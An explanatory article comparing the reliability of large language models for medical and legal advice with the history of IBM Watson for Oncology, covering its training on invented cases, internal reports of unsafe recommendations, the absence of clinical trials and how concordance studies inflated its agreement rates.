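# How reliable language models are for legal and medical advice, and why IBM Watson is cited as a warning

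## Watson, language models and the comparison between them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on very large amounts of human-written text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Many people now ask them medical and legal questions. eWeek's *OpenAI Offers Medical Assistance With ChatGPT Health Launch* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. People disagree about how far to rely on the answers, and sceptics cite IBM's Watson as one precedent.

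The original Watson was a machine that won a television quiz in 2011. IBM then used the name for a range of commercial products, including Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments for individual patients. IBM sold it to hospitals on five continents before anyone had shown that it helped patients, and it later failed commercially. The comparison with language models draws on this history, but the quiz machine, the cancer product and today's language models work quite differently, and the strength of the comparison depends partly on those differences.

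### The quiz machine

*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show in which three contestants race to buzz in and answer clues on almost any subject. A wrong answer costs money, so players have about three seconds to judge whether an answer is worth the risk. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how IBM's machine did this. Watson first analysed the clue to determine what type of thing the answer should be, such as a chess move or a president. It then searched its stored text, which included encyclopedias, dictionaries and newswire articles, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. Other programs looked for evidence for or against each candidate and scored it. A machine-learning step merged the scores into one confidence figure per candidate, and Watson buzzed only if the highest figure passed a threshold.

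Much of Watson's accuracy came from being able to leave clues unanswered. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a system that gets 40% of clues right when it answers all of them. If its confidence figures were perfect and it answered only the half it was most confident about, it would get 80% of those right. IBM's target was to answer about 70% of clues and get more than 80% of those right. Human champions typically won the buzzer on 40% to 50% of clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. In matches broadcast from 14 to 16 February 2011, Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful players.

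### What IBM sold next

IBM had identified possible markets for Watson before the broadcast. Ferrucci's 2010 slides, also titled *Building Watson*, list "Legal" and "Healthcare" among the fields where customers might want such a system. At IBM's viewing event for the final match, Katherine Frase, a vice president of IBM Research, named health care, law and call centres as uses, according to *IBM's Watson* (Taft, 2011). The next day, IBM announced a research agreement with the speech-recognition company Nuance, and the two companies expected to start selling medical products within 18 to 24 months.

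However, the program that won the quiz was of little use in a hospital. In *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2015), Watson engineer Mike Barborak gave the example of a patient who hands over hundreds of pages of medical records and asks what is wrong. Barborak said this "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer". IBM and its partners therefore developed separate medical systems, all under the Watson name.

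Watson for Oncology came out of IBM's partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Its core was a set of training cases written by doctors at the hospital. Each case described a patient by defined attributes, such as tumour characteristics, genetic profile and earlier treatments, and gave the treatment the doctors would recommend. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a study co-written by IBM staff, reports 270 attributes for breast cancer and describes the training cases as the system's "source of ground truth". For each new patient, the software returned a ranked list of treatments, with green for recommended, yellow for worth considering and red for not recommended. It also attached articles from journals and guidelines that matched the patient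 and the treatment.

A 2017 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the articles did not produce Watson's recommendations. STAT's reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer, where three oncologists had to choose what the system should recommend after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. They had little evidence to go on. One of them said, "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," but the group continued through the scenarios. The training also did not use outcomes, such as whether patients lived longer. Users could easily miss this. A doctor at a Florida hospital told STAT that he described the system to patients as "a worldwide consultation".

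The design did have one safeguard. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, from a Chinese lung cancer centre, reports that when a doctor entered a case the product did not cover, the system labelled it out of scope and gave no recommendation.

IBM took longer to apply Watson to law. In February 2011 its general counsel, Robert Weber, suggested that lawyers could have a "digital associate" and predicted that the technology would do well on a multistate bar exam (ABA Journal, *Watson Computer, Making 'Jeopardy' Debut, Could Do Associate Research, IBM GC Says*). Four years later, Ferrauiola (2015), a lawyer for IBM's Watson group, still described legal products as a plan in *Cognitive Computing Will Transform Professions*.

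ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up outside IBM, tried to bring Watson into law. It began in 2014 as a student entry in an IBM contest for Watson applications. In about 2015 its chief executive, Andrew Arruda, called Watson "one of the key components" of the product, with the company's own legal layer on top, in Legal Futures' *Legal research pioneers to bring "artificially intelligent attorney" to UK*. A year or so later, CBS News' *First there was Jeopardy-winning Watson* described ROSS as "powered by Watson" and reported its first licence to a law firm. But LawNext (2019) reported that the founders had developed only the prototype on Watson and had built the commercial product from scratch. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless ROSS replaced Watson in between. Either way, ROSS is a poor test of Watson in law because it shut down under a copyright lawsuit from Thomson Reuters,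 the owner of the Westlaw legal database, according to LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020), and the suit concerned copying, not the quality of ROSS's answers.

### How a language model produces an answer

Nobody enters recommendations into a large language model. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the program is good at one task: given a stretch of text, estimate which word or fragment of a word (a "token") comes next. To answer a question, the model takes the question as its opening text, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. For a question *q* and an answer made of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

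P(*x*₁ | *q*) × P(*x*₂ | *q*, *x*₁) × P(*x*₃ | *q*, *x*₁, *x*₂) × …

Developers then train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers, which makes helpful and correct answers more probable. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they still generate text by predicting what is probable. Roustan and Bastardot (2025) conclude in *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models* that factual accuracy is not the goal of this procedure. The output is accurate only to the extent that probable text is also true.

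A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false, or that the source cited for it does not support, though studies define the term differently. In 2023 researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, asked GPT-3.5 for cancer treatments, a task close to the one IBM had sold Watson for Oncology to do. They counted any recommended treatment entirely missing from the national guidelines as a hallucination, and found one in 12.5% of cases, according to Harvard Gazette's *Need cancer treatment advice?* (2023). American Hospital Association's *ChatGPT's Performance Found Lacking on Cancer Treatment Recommendations* reported that about a third of the recommendations departed from the guidelines at least in part. The wrong ones tended to appear among right ones, where even experts had trouble spotting them. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its error rate is not a guide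 to those of models in late 2026.

The more lasting problem is that a language model's errors are hard to spot. It produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, in the same grammar and tone. Readers have learned to treat fluent use of medical or legal vocabulary as a sign of competence, because in people it usually goes with years of training, but a language model can be fluent without being competent. The quiz-playing version of Watson did not answer when its confidence fell below a threshold. A language model can express doubt in words, but whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy (its calibration) has to be measured separately.

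Many products now use retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. The system first searches a collection of documents, such as clinical guidelines or court decisions, then gives the model the passages it finds along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. This reverses the order in Watson for Oncology, where the recommendation came from the training doctors gave the system and the literature served as support. Retrieval can bring in material newer than the model's training, and it gives the reader sources to check. Either step can still fail, because the search may return an overruled case or the model may misstate a sound one. Roustan and Bastardot warn that search tools and links to sources do not guarantee an answer without hallucinations.

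### What "reliable" can mean

A "reliable" language model may be one that is right on average, for example by answering 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The word may also mean that the model is right every time someone asks a given question, which is a much stronger claim. A model with a 90% average might fail on the same 100 questions at every attempt, or it might have a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question each time. In the second case, if the attempts are independent, the probability of five correct answers in a row to the same question is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Roustan and Bastardot note that the content of an answer can vary considerably when a user repeats an identical query.

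A run of good answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, recounts that the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asked whether it is fair to hold a doctor responsible for the mistake of a system that "was right the last 20 times". A system that errs on one question in 20 still has about a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

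A correct answer may still not be useful to the person who asks. At the Florida hospital, STAT's reporters watched Watson for Oncology recommend a chemotherapy regimen that oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. One of them said the attached articles made him more confident, but the advice told him nothing new. When a member of the public uses a language model, the problem is more likely to be that the question omits something important. If someone leaves out a pregnancy or a filing deadline and the model does not prompt for it, the answer can be correct for a different case.

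### The warning

People who cite Watson as a warning argue that IBM used an impressive public demonstration and a trusted name to sell medical advice, which can kill when it is wrong, before there was independent evidence that the advice helped. The demonstration turned out to be a poor guide to how well the product worked. Companies with well-known names are now bringing language models into medicine after impressive demonstrations, so on this argument hospitals, law firms and the public should ask for the evidence first.

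The history is well supported. Three years after sales began, STAT found that no independent study had examined whether Watson for Oncology worked and that IBM had run no clinical trial. Andrew Norden, who had just left IBM, where he was a deputy health chief, replied by asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. His comparison assumes that Watson's benefit was as obvious as a parachute's, but a ranked list of treatments doesn't show whether patients will live longer.

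Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen who had visited IBM's Watson team, was early to compare Watson with language models. In *LLM hype brings memories of IBM Watson* (Reiter, 2023), he wrote that both had "very impressive demos, but less in the way of solid commercial success stories". He recalled an IBM presentation to oil and gas executives at which one executive said he could not see how Watson would help him run his platforms, and no one from IBM responded. But Reiter was writing about sales to businesses in general, not medical or legal advice, and he called language models "much more exciting and powerful than Watson".

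Part of his complaint is out of date, because language models have far more users than Watson for Oncology, which had agreements with some 50 hospitals in 2017. But wide use is not evidence of benefit, and a lack of such evidence matters more when more people are using the models. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, presented as a bid for personal health data. The blogger Van Tran (2026) lists Memorial Sloan Kettering, which trained Watson for Oncology, among the hospitals due to receive a companion product, so it appears to be an early customer. The hospital may have forgotten the Watson episode, or it may know better than most what to check. The technology news site CTech compared the launch to Watson Health, "the most visible failure of the previous decade", but argued that better models and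 clearer uses make the move more plausible this time.

### The reply

A defender of language models can accept all of this history and still argue that it doesn't apply to them. Watson for Oncology relied on the preferences of a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, who had covered seven types of cancer after nearly six years of work. When guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed within a week, Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, admitted that the system could not "turn around on a dime". A language model, the defender can say, takes questions on any disease or area of law without waiting for a small group of experts to train it on each one, and retrieval can supply the latest guideline.

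Today's models are also far more capable. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reported in August that AI had become very good at diagnosis, while doctors remained better at weighing treatment options. This progress only partly distinguishes today's models from Watson for Oncology, whose whole job was weighing treatment options. Language models are also easier for outsiders to test. IBM had not opened its product to critical review by outside scientists, whereas anyone can put questions to a public chatbot, and the Mass General Brigham results came out less than a year after ChatGPT did. The warning from Watson is strongest where evidence is missing, and outsiders can collect that evidence for language models.

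The other part of the reply is that many people who consult a language model have no doctor or lawyer to consult instead. Arruda told CBS News in 2016 that 80% of Americans who need a lawyer cannot afford one. The figure suited his sales pitch, but the problem is real. In *A Giant Leap*, Wachter (2026) argues that AI does not have to be perfect to be worth using in a health system with soaring costs and exhausted clinicians. He had been skeptical of Watson, telling IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that he did not think anyone would call it a transformative technology.

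This is a serious argument, but IBM made it too. Its executives told STAT that they wanted to "democratize" medical knowledge, and Ferrauiola promised the same for law. Many patients did lack a cancer specialist in 2017, but that did not show that Watson for Oncology helped them. The argument holds only if people without a professional do better with the model than without it. Some would otherwise wait, ask a pharmacist or go to a free legal clinic, and a wrong answer that sounds right could leave them worse off. A trial can measure this if it tracks what people do after reading the answer.

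## What happened to Watson for Oncology

IBM had no trial of that kind when it began selling Watson for Oncology around 2015. Four years later, no study had shown that patients benefited, according to *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019). Hospitals bought the product largely because of Watson's quiz victory, the reputation of Memorial Sloan Kettering and IBM's account, much of it wrong, of what the software had learned there.

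### The partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering

The partnership began in 2012. The original plan was for Watson to learn from the published cancer literature and real patients' records. Strickland describes the hope that it would compare hundreds of variables, including treatments and their outcomes, and find patterns doctors had missed.

The hospital's president, Craig Thompson, expected most physicians to be using some form of the technology within a decade, according to *The future of health care could be elementary with Watson* (2013), a news item in the Canadian Medical Association Journal. MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, reported that the hospital's team spent about 15,000 hours loading Watson with thousands of patient cases and 12 million pages of medical literature. An article in Fortune said patients elsewhere would receive the same care as if they had travelled to the hospital's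 offices in Manhattan. The hospital's spokeswoman, Caitlin Hool, later conceded that the tool was "not equivalent to the cancer care delivered at MSK", according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

The plan first ran into trouble with the medical literature. Watson soon learned to pick out the main result of a clinical study, but doctors often change their practice because of something else in the article. Mark Kris, who led the hospital's side of the work, gave Strickland an example from 2018. US regulators had approved a drug for any tumour with a particular mutation, based on dramatic results in 55 patients. Only four of them had lung cancer, yet Kris and his colleagues wanted to test every lung cancer patient for the mutation. Four patients were too few to change Watson's conclusions. Well before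 2018, the hospital's doctors had begun to work around this kind of problem by inventing patients, which they called synthetic cases, for Watson to learn from.

The hospital gave STAT a different reason. It had used historical cases in 2014, but IBM decided that synthetic ones were more suitable because old records show what doctors did under old standards of care. That is reasonable, but the switch also meant giving up the original ambition of learning from real patients and their outcomes, which might have revealed something the trainers didn't know. Software trained on invented patients can only reproduce its trainers' opinions.

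### The MD Anderson project

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a separate tool called Oncology Expert Advisor. It was meant to read patients' electronic records and the medical literature, recommend treatments, and match patients with clinical trials. It never became a commercial product, and IBM has stressed that it was not Watson for Oncology.

Science-Based Medicine, a blog on medical evidence, noted from reporting in Forbes that the hospital paid for the project, whereas companies normally pay research centres to study their products. If the tool had gone into full operation, the hospital would also have owed IBM about a third of the value it gained, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, according to Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts*. The project began with a single bone-marrow disease. Eighteen months later the team asked for another $14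 million to add five types of leukaemia, and it then moved on to lung cancer. Planned pilots at two other hospitals never happened, according to a Forbes report that Best Practice AI quotes.

Medical records were a serious obstacle because they had gaps, ambiguous notes and events out of order. In a 2018 paper that Strickland describes, the team reported that the tool extracted clear concepts such as a diagnosis with 90% to 96% accuracy, but time-dependent information, such as when a patient had received each therapy, with only 63% to 65%. Those errors matter because the choice of the next cancer treatment depends on the earlier ones. MD Anderson then changed to a new electronic record system, and Watson could not access the patient data in it, according to Lohr's 2021 New York Times article, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*

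IBM withdrew its support in September 2016. The University of Texas then audited the project and put its cost at $62.1 million. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reported that MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules. Fees to the consulting firm PwC were repeatedly just below the amount that required board approval, and the project's leader, Lynda Chin, had not obtained approval from the hospital's information technology department.

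IBM said the tool had agreed with experts 90% of the time and "could have been deployed", MM+M reported. The audit offers some support for this. *The Shaming of Watson*, Selanikio's defence of IBM, includes a passage in which the auditors record what cancer doctors told them: a pilot in lung cancer had come close to 90% accuracy, but the tool needed significant updating before further tests. Selanikio concludes that Watson was the only thing the audit did not find fault with. But the audit's title, given in full in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, begins "Special Review of Procurement Procedures", and a review of purchasing can't establish whether the software was good or bad.

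Chin told STAT that the decisive problem was a lack of data, since even 10,000 lung cancer patients are too few to show which subgroups respond to which drug. But she told the auditors that outside partners had shown little interest and that security reviews had taken too long. Dinsmore blames poor management. He doubts that messy records were decisive, because the team would probably not have asked to expand a project it could not carry out. This assumes the team could judge its own progress well, and his other criticisms give reason to doubt that. The $62 million is better evidence of how badly a hospital can run such a project, and of how hard medical records are to read, than of the quality of Watson's advice.

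### What IBM sold and how doctors trained it

In 2015 IBM set up Watson Health as a separate business. The Center for Genetics and Society's *IBM CEO* (2015) quotes a television interview in which IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, called health care "our moonshot" and said she was "absolutely positive" about it. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. Some also paid consultants, and connecting the software to a hospital's records was expensive. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of only two American hospitals using Watson for Oncology in 2017, a nurse typed in the patients' details by hand.

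STAT's reporters found in 2017 that Watson created no new knowledge, although an IBM sales representative claimed it could find "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, denied that training at a single hospital had biased the system: "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." But the articles and studies in the system did not determine its recommendations, so adding more of them could not remove the trainers' bias. IBM later said that DiSanzo had been talking about Watson in general.

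At the bladder-cancer session that STAT attended, five IBM engineers met with a surgeon, a radiation oncologist and a specialist in drug treatment. The options for patients whose chemotherapy had failed included removing the bladder and giving more chemotherapy, this time with radiation. The surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients and that in his experience they do not live longer after it. The doctors had to give each option a colour even where no trial could settle the choice.

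Doctors make such choices every week, and a panel of specialists may well make them better than a general physician would. Andrew Seidman, who led the session, defended the practice on these grounds, calling the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and arguing that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. But a doctor in another country who saw an option marked green could not tell whether it was based on a large trial or on a discussion among specialists in Manhattan.

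The attached articles could make this worse. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only after the cancer had reached the nodes. The study Watson displayed in support was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and the software could not explain why it had suggested the drug for patients whose cancer had not.

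This way of training also made Watson slow to update. Preparing it for bladder cancer took months of meetings, and a change in treatment guidelines meant more manual work. "You have to put in the literature, you have to put in cases," Kris told STAT. Later sessions were to add real patients from the hospital, but only to reinforce what the doctors had already taught. In August 2018 the Wall Street Journal found that treatments were changing faster than Watson's trainers could update the system (passage copied in the blog post *IBM Has a Watson Dilemma*, pbokelly, 2018).

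### The internal slides

In July 2018 STAT published parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden had given to colleagues in June and July 2017, shortly before he left IBM. Norden reported that IBM's medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". He blamed much of this on the training. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using hypothetical patients, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many cases it needed. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Some recommendations also departed from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines, which many American oncologists follow.

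IBM described the system differently to customers. In February 2017 it wrote on its website that Watson compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". With eight cancers and the range Norden gave, the total could have reached a few thousand, but doctors had made these cases up. In the spring of 2018, almost a year after Norden's presentations, IBM senior vice president John Kelly said that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". DiSanzo told STAT in June 2017 that doctors would revolt if she took Watson away. That same month, Norden showed colleagues a remark from a doctor at the Jupiter hospital, who called the product "a piece of s—" and said, "We bought it for marketing".

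In the most alarming example, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal haemorrhage, and its label carries the strongest type of US safety warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. Nobody has published evidence against this. The example is still troubling because a doctor would consider the warning basic knowledge, and the software had evidently not learned to apply it.

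STAT found no mention in the slides of any patient being harmed. Other outlets treated this as evidence of safety. Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed, and Healthcare Dive wrote that none had died because of the advice. The slides support neither claim. Harm from a poor choice of cancer drug is hard to notice in a single patient, who may have died anyway, and IBM had published no study of patients' outcomes that could have revealed it.

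### What IBM and the hospital answered

IBM told Morris that STAT's report was "not an accurate or timely representation". The complaint about timing had some merit, because the slides were a year old and IBM had since issued 11 software releases, some of which added national guidelines. Norden had suggested basing the recommendations on standard guidelines, and a 2021 paper by Suwanvecho and colleagues describes a product that incorporates them, so IBM seems to have acted on at least part of the internal criticism. The hospital said that the slides reflected "the robust nature of the process" and that the treating doctor always makes the decision.

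Kelly published a longer reply in August 2018, after the Wall Street Journal had reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had halted or shrunk their cancer projects with Watson. He wrote that IBM had asked whether Watson could help oncologists make better decisions and that the answer was "a resounding 'yes'", according to Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*. But both of his specific examples were about a different product, Watson for Genomics, which matched patients' gene mutations with drugs and trials. One was a contract extension with the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The other was a University of North Carolina study in which the product found new, potentially treatable mutations in 32% of patients, though finding a mutation doesn't mean the patient was helped. Kelly's totals of 230 hospitals and 84,000 patients also combined three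 Watson products.

### Why IBM did not have to run a trial

Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, told STAT that neither the United States nor South Korea required a clinical trial before IBM could sell Watson for Oncology. IBM had argued to Congress that Watson was not a medical device and so did not need trials to prove it was safe and effective, according to *IBM lobbies Congress to ease FDA regulations on Watson* in Becker's Hospital Review. Fierce Healthcare reported that IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017, although the company said that only a fraction of this concerned health software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some medical software from regulation but gave IBM less protection than it had wanted.

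Norden made the parachute comparison in response to the suggestion that IBM should have run a trial anyway. He told STAT that bringing the best information to a medical decision was "a no-brainer". Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, argued instead that because Watson had a role in treating patients, "you should have to prove that there's safety and efficacy" before selling it.

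Norden's own slides undermine his comparison with parachutes, because they show he was worried about what a trial might find. In June 2017 he had warned colleagues that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best and have serious adverse business consequences at worst". He also thought the system, as designed at the time, was unlikely to improve compliance with guidelines, costs or measures of quality. Choi, who had not seen the slides, guessed in 2017 that IBM was avoiding a trial for this reason. Hospitals were already buying the product, so a good result would have added little to sales and a poor one could have done a lot of damage.

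### The withdrawal and the sale

DiSanzo stepped down as head of Watson Health in October 2018 and Kelly took over, according to KFF Health News' *Head of IBM Watson Health To Depart Following Three Years At Helm* (2018). Kris was still hopeful about the technology the next year, calling it "a long haul, but it's worth it" in an interview that Dark Daily quotes. IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020 and also shelved Watson for Oncology, according to Lohr.

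MM+M reported that by 2021 Watson Health was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year without making a profit. IBM had spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and scans. In 2022 it sold Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative. The buyer got mainly data and analytics products, since IBM had already given up on Watson for Oncology.

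### Why it failed

Marketing is the most common explanation for the failure of Watson for Oncology, and people inside IBM had warned about it early. Lohr reports that David Ferrucci, who led the team behind the quiz-playing Watson, told business colleagues that the system was built for a trivia game and might fail a second-grade reading test. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recommended starting with narrow tasks, such as predicting whether a person would react badly to a specific drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. Journalists helped spread IBM's claims, and MM+M admitted in 2021 that its staff had come away from a 2016 visit to IBM "a bit too dazzled".

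Marketing explains why IBM picked such a hard task and why hospitals bought the product before it was ready, but there must be another reason oncologists found so little use for it once they had it.

The training explains more of that. Training on invented patients is not necessarily a mistake, but Jonathan Chen of Stanford University told STAT that he would want evidence that they resembled real ones. IBM does not seem to have had any. Better cases would have reduced the number of dangerous recommendations, but they would only have made Watson a more faithful copy of the hospital's doctors, which would not have given an experienced oncologist much that was new.

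Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, summarises an article in MIT's Technology Review which argued that Watson's troubles had more to do with the supply and quality of data than with the technology. This explanation fits MD Anderson well but Watson for Oncology less well, because a nurse could type in the patient's details and the system still had little to offer. Poor data was a bigger obstacle to the original plan of learning from past patients, but it was only part of the problem. Strickland points out that a pattern found in old records would count only as a correlation, and doctors would want a controlled study before acting on it.

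Differences in local practice hurt sales abroad. A Danish hospital dropped Watson after its doctors agreed with only about a third of the recommendations. In South Korea, national insurance did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. IBM let hospitals adapt the system, but Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok, told STAT that doctors there did not see the point of teaching Watson their own treatments so that it could repeat them back.

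Chen thought the adapted system was far more valuable at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed its suggestions almost 100% of the time. This may have been the best use anyone found for Watson for Oncology, and it is the strongest case against dismissing the product. However, Chen's company was the hospital's majority owner, and he offered no results for patients. It was also the riskiest use, because the hospital had no oncologist to notice if Watson recommended bevacizumab for a bleeding patient. Norden himself told STAT that no computer system was ready to go out into the world "without a measure of expert human oversight".

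The business model made these problems harder to fix. Hospitals with good oncologists had little reason to pay up to $1,000 a patient for advice they already had, while the hospitals with the most to gain were often in poorer countries. According to former insiders who spoke to Lohr, the managers in charge came mostly from sales and services, and product specialists might have seen the technology's limits sooner. The evidence suggests that Watson for Oncology failed mainly because it told specialists too little that they didn't already know. IBM's marketing and its reluctance to run a rigorous study meant that this took longer to discover.

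Some observers thought the press had been unfair. Selanikio objected that STAT had treated it as a disappointment when Watson chose the same chemotherapy as a specialist with more than a decade of training, which he considered a remarkable achievement for a computer. Some doctors also found Watson useful. S. P. Somashekhar, of Manipal Hospitals in India, told STAT that for every case his board of 20 physicians discussed, it had no time for five others, and that Watson could deal with a case in seconds. Selanikio accepted that IBM had exaggerated and that Watson needed more clinical validation. His defence relies heavily on studies in which Watson agreed with doctors, and Norden had told colleagues that IBM's studies of this kind were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

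## The studies that compared Watson's advice with doctors' decisions

Most published research on Watson for Oncology consists of agreement studies. Researchers take patients whose doctors have already chosen a treatment, enter the patients' details into the software and look for the doctors' choice on Watson's list of treatments. It may be marked green (recommended), yellow (worth considering) or red (not recommended), or it may not be on the list. The agreement rate, called concordance in the Watson papers, is the share of patients for whom the doctors' choice matches Watson's advice. In many of the studies, the doctors were a tumour board, a panel of specialists who meet to decide how to treat individual patients.

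Such a study is quick and puts nobody at risk, because the software has no influence on the treatment. It is a reasonable early test, since frequent disagreement with good oncologists would be a reason to doubt the system. IBM also used the results as advertising. In a blog post, it reported that Watson had matched the tumour board at Manipal, a hospital in Bangalore, India, in 96% of lung cancers, 93% of rectal cancers and 81% of colon cancers.

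### The range of results

The lowest well-known agreement rate, about 33%, comes from Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, which turned Watson down. The hospital's study was still unpublished when STAT reported it in 2017. Leif Jensen, who directs the centre that includes the oncology department, complained in Scientific American that Watson put too much weight on American studies and too little on European and international ones.

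Agreement between Watson and doctors varied widely even for one type of cancer, gastric (stomach) cancer. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) compared Watson with a team at Gil Medical Center in South Korea on 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer and found 87.7% agreement, counting yellow options as agreement. It also cites earlier rates of 78% in Thailand and 21.8% in China. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 54.5% agreement among 235 patients in Qingdao, China.

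IBM updated the software between some of these studies, but differences in local practice probably matter more. In half of the 38 cases where the Korean team chose none of Watson's green options, it chose the drug S-1 alone, an accepted treatment in Korea after stomach surgery. In Qingdao, 55 of the 107 disagreements were over a combination of S-1 and oxaliplatin that Watson did not offer. Tian and colleagues calculate that adding this combination to Watson's list would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. The agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how closely a hospital's usual treatments match those of Memorial Sloan Kettering.

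*Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 studies of cancer software, 23 of them on Watson. For colorectal cancer, Watson's agreement with doctors ranged from 49% to 91% across studies. Some of this spread is probably due to differences in how agreement was counted, because the 49% appears to include only treatments Watson marked green (recommended), while other figures also include those marked yellow (for consideration).

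### How the counting changes the rate

In *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), doctors chose one of Watson's green options for 46.4% of the 69 patients. Counting yellow options as well raised the agreement to 87.0%.

In larger samples, the agreement rate also depends on whether yellow counts. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies, seven of which gave a full breakdown, covering 1,738 cases. Watson marked the doctors' choice green in 959 cases, yellow in 503 and red in 166, and the choice was unavailable in Watson in the other 110. Agreement is therefore 55% if only green counts and 84% if yellow counts too.

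A good argument for counting yellow options as agreement is that cancer guidelines often allow several treatments. In Kim's study, the doctors followed the American national guidelines in 67 of 69 cases and Watson's green option followed them in 61, yet the two matched in only 32. At most ten of the 37 disagreements involved a departure from the guidelines, so in at least 27 the guidelines allowed both treatments. The argument against is that a long enough list will contain almost anything. Enrico Coiera, who writes on health informatics, argued in *Journal Review* (2018) that if Watson simply listed the ten most likely treatments in an Indian study, the doctors' choice would often be among them. He could not find out from the paper how long the yellow list was.

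The study he was reviewing is the best known. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, reported that Watson and the tumour board at Manipal agreed on 93% of 638 breast cancers. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, but Watson gave its advice in 2016, when newer treatments were available. To correct for this, the researchers asked the board to reconsider the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, without showing it Watson's advice.

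The researchers did not ask the doctors to reconsider the cases where they had agreed with Watson, so, as Coiera points out, the agreement rate could only stay the same or go up. Presumably the doctors would have changed some of those decisions too, in some cases away from Watson's advice. Before the second review, the rate was 73%, or 46% if yellow options did not count. An IBM blog post about an earlier version of the study disclosed the 73%, but first gave the rate after the second review, which was 90% in that version.

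| Study | Cases | Green only | Green or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, gastric, South Korea | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, colorectal, South Korea | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Tian and colleagues, gastric, China | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| Somashekhar and colleagues, breast, India, original decisions | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| The same cases after the second review | 638 | 62% | 93% |
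| Zhou and colleagues, seven studies pooled | 1,738 | 55% | 84% |

This problem also affects the meta-analysis. Two studies led by Somashekhar supplied 1,000 of its 1,738 cases. Zhou and colleagues also give 89% agreement for 890 breast cancer patients, which is arithmetically possible only if they used the Indian figures from after the second review. Using the original decisions would lower the pooled rates from 55% to about 49% for green options alone, and from 84% to about 77% with yellow included.

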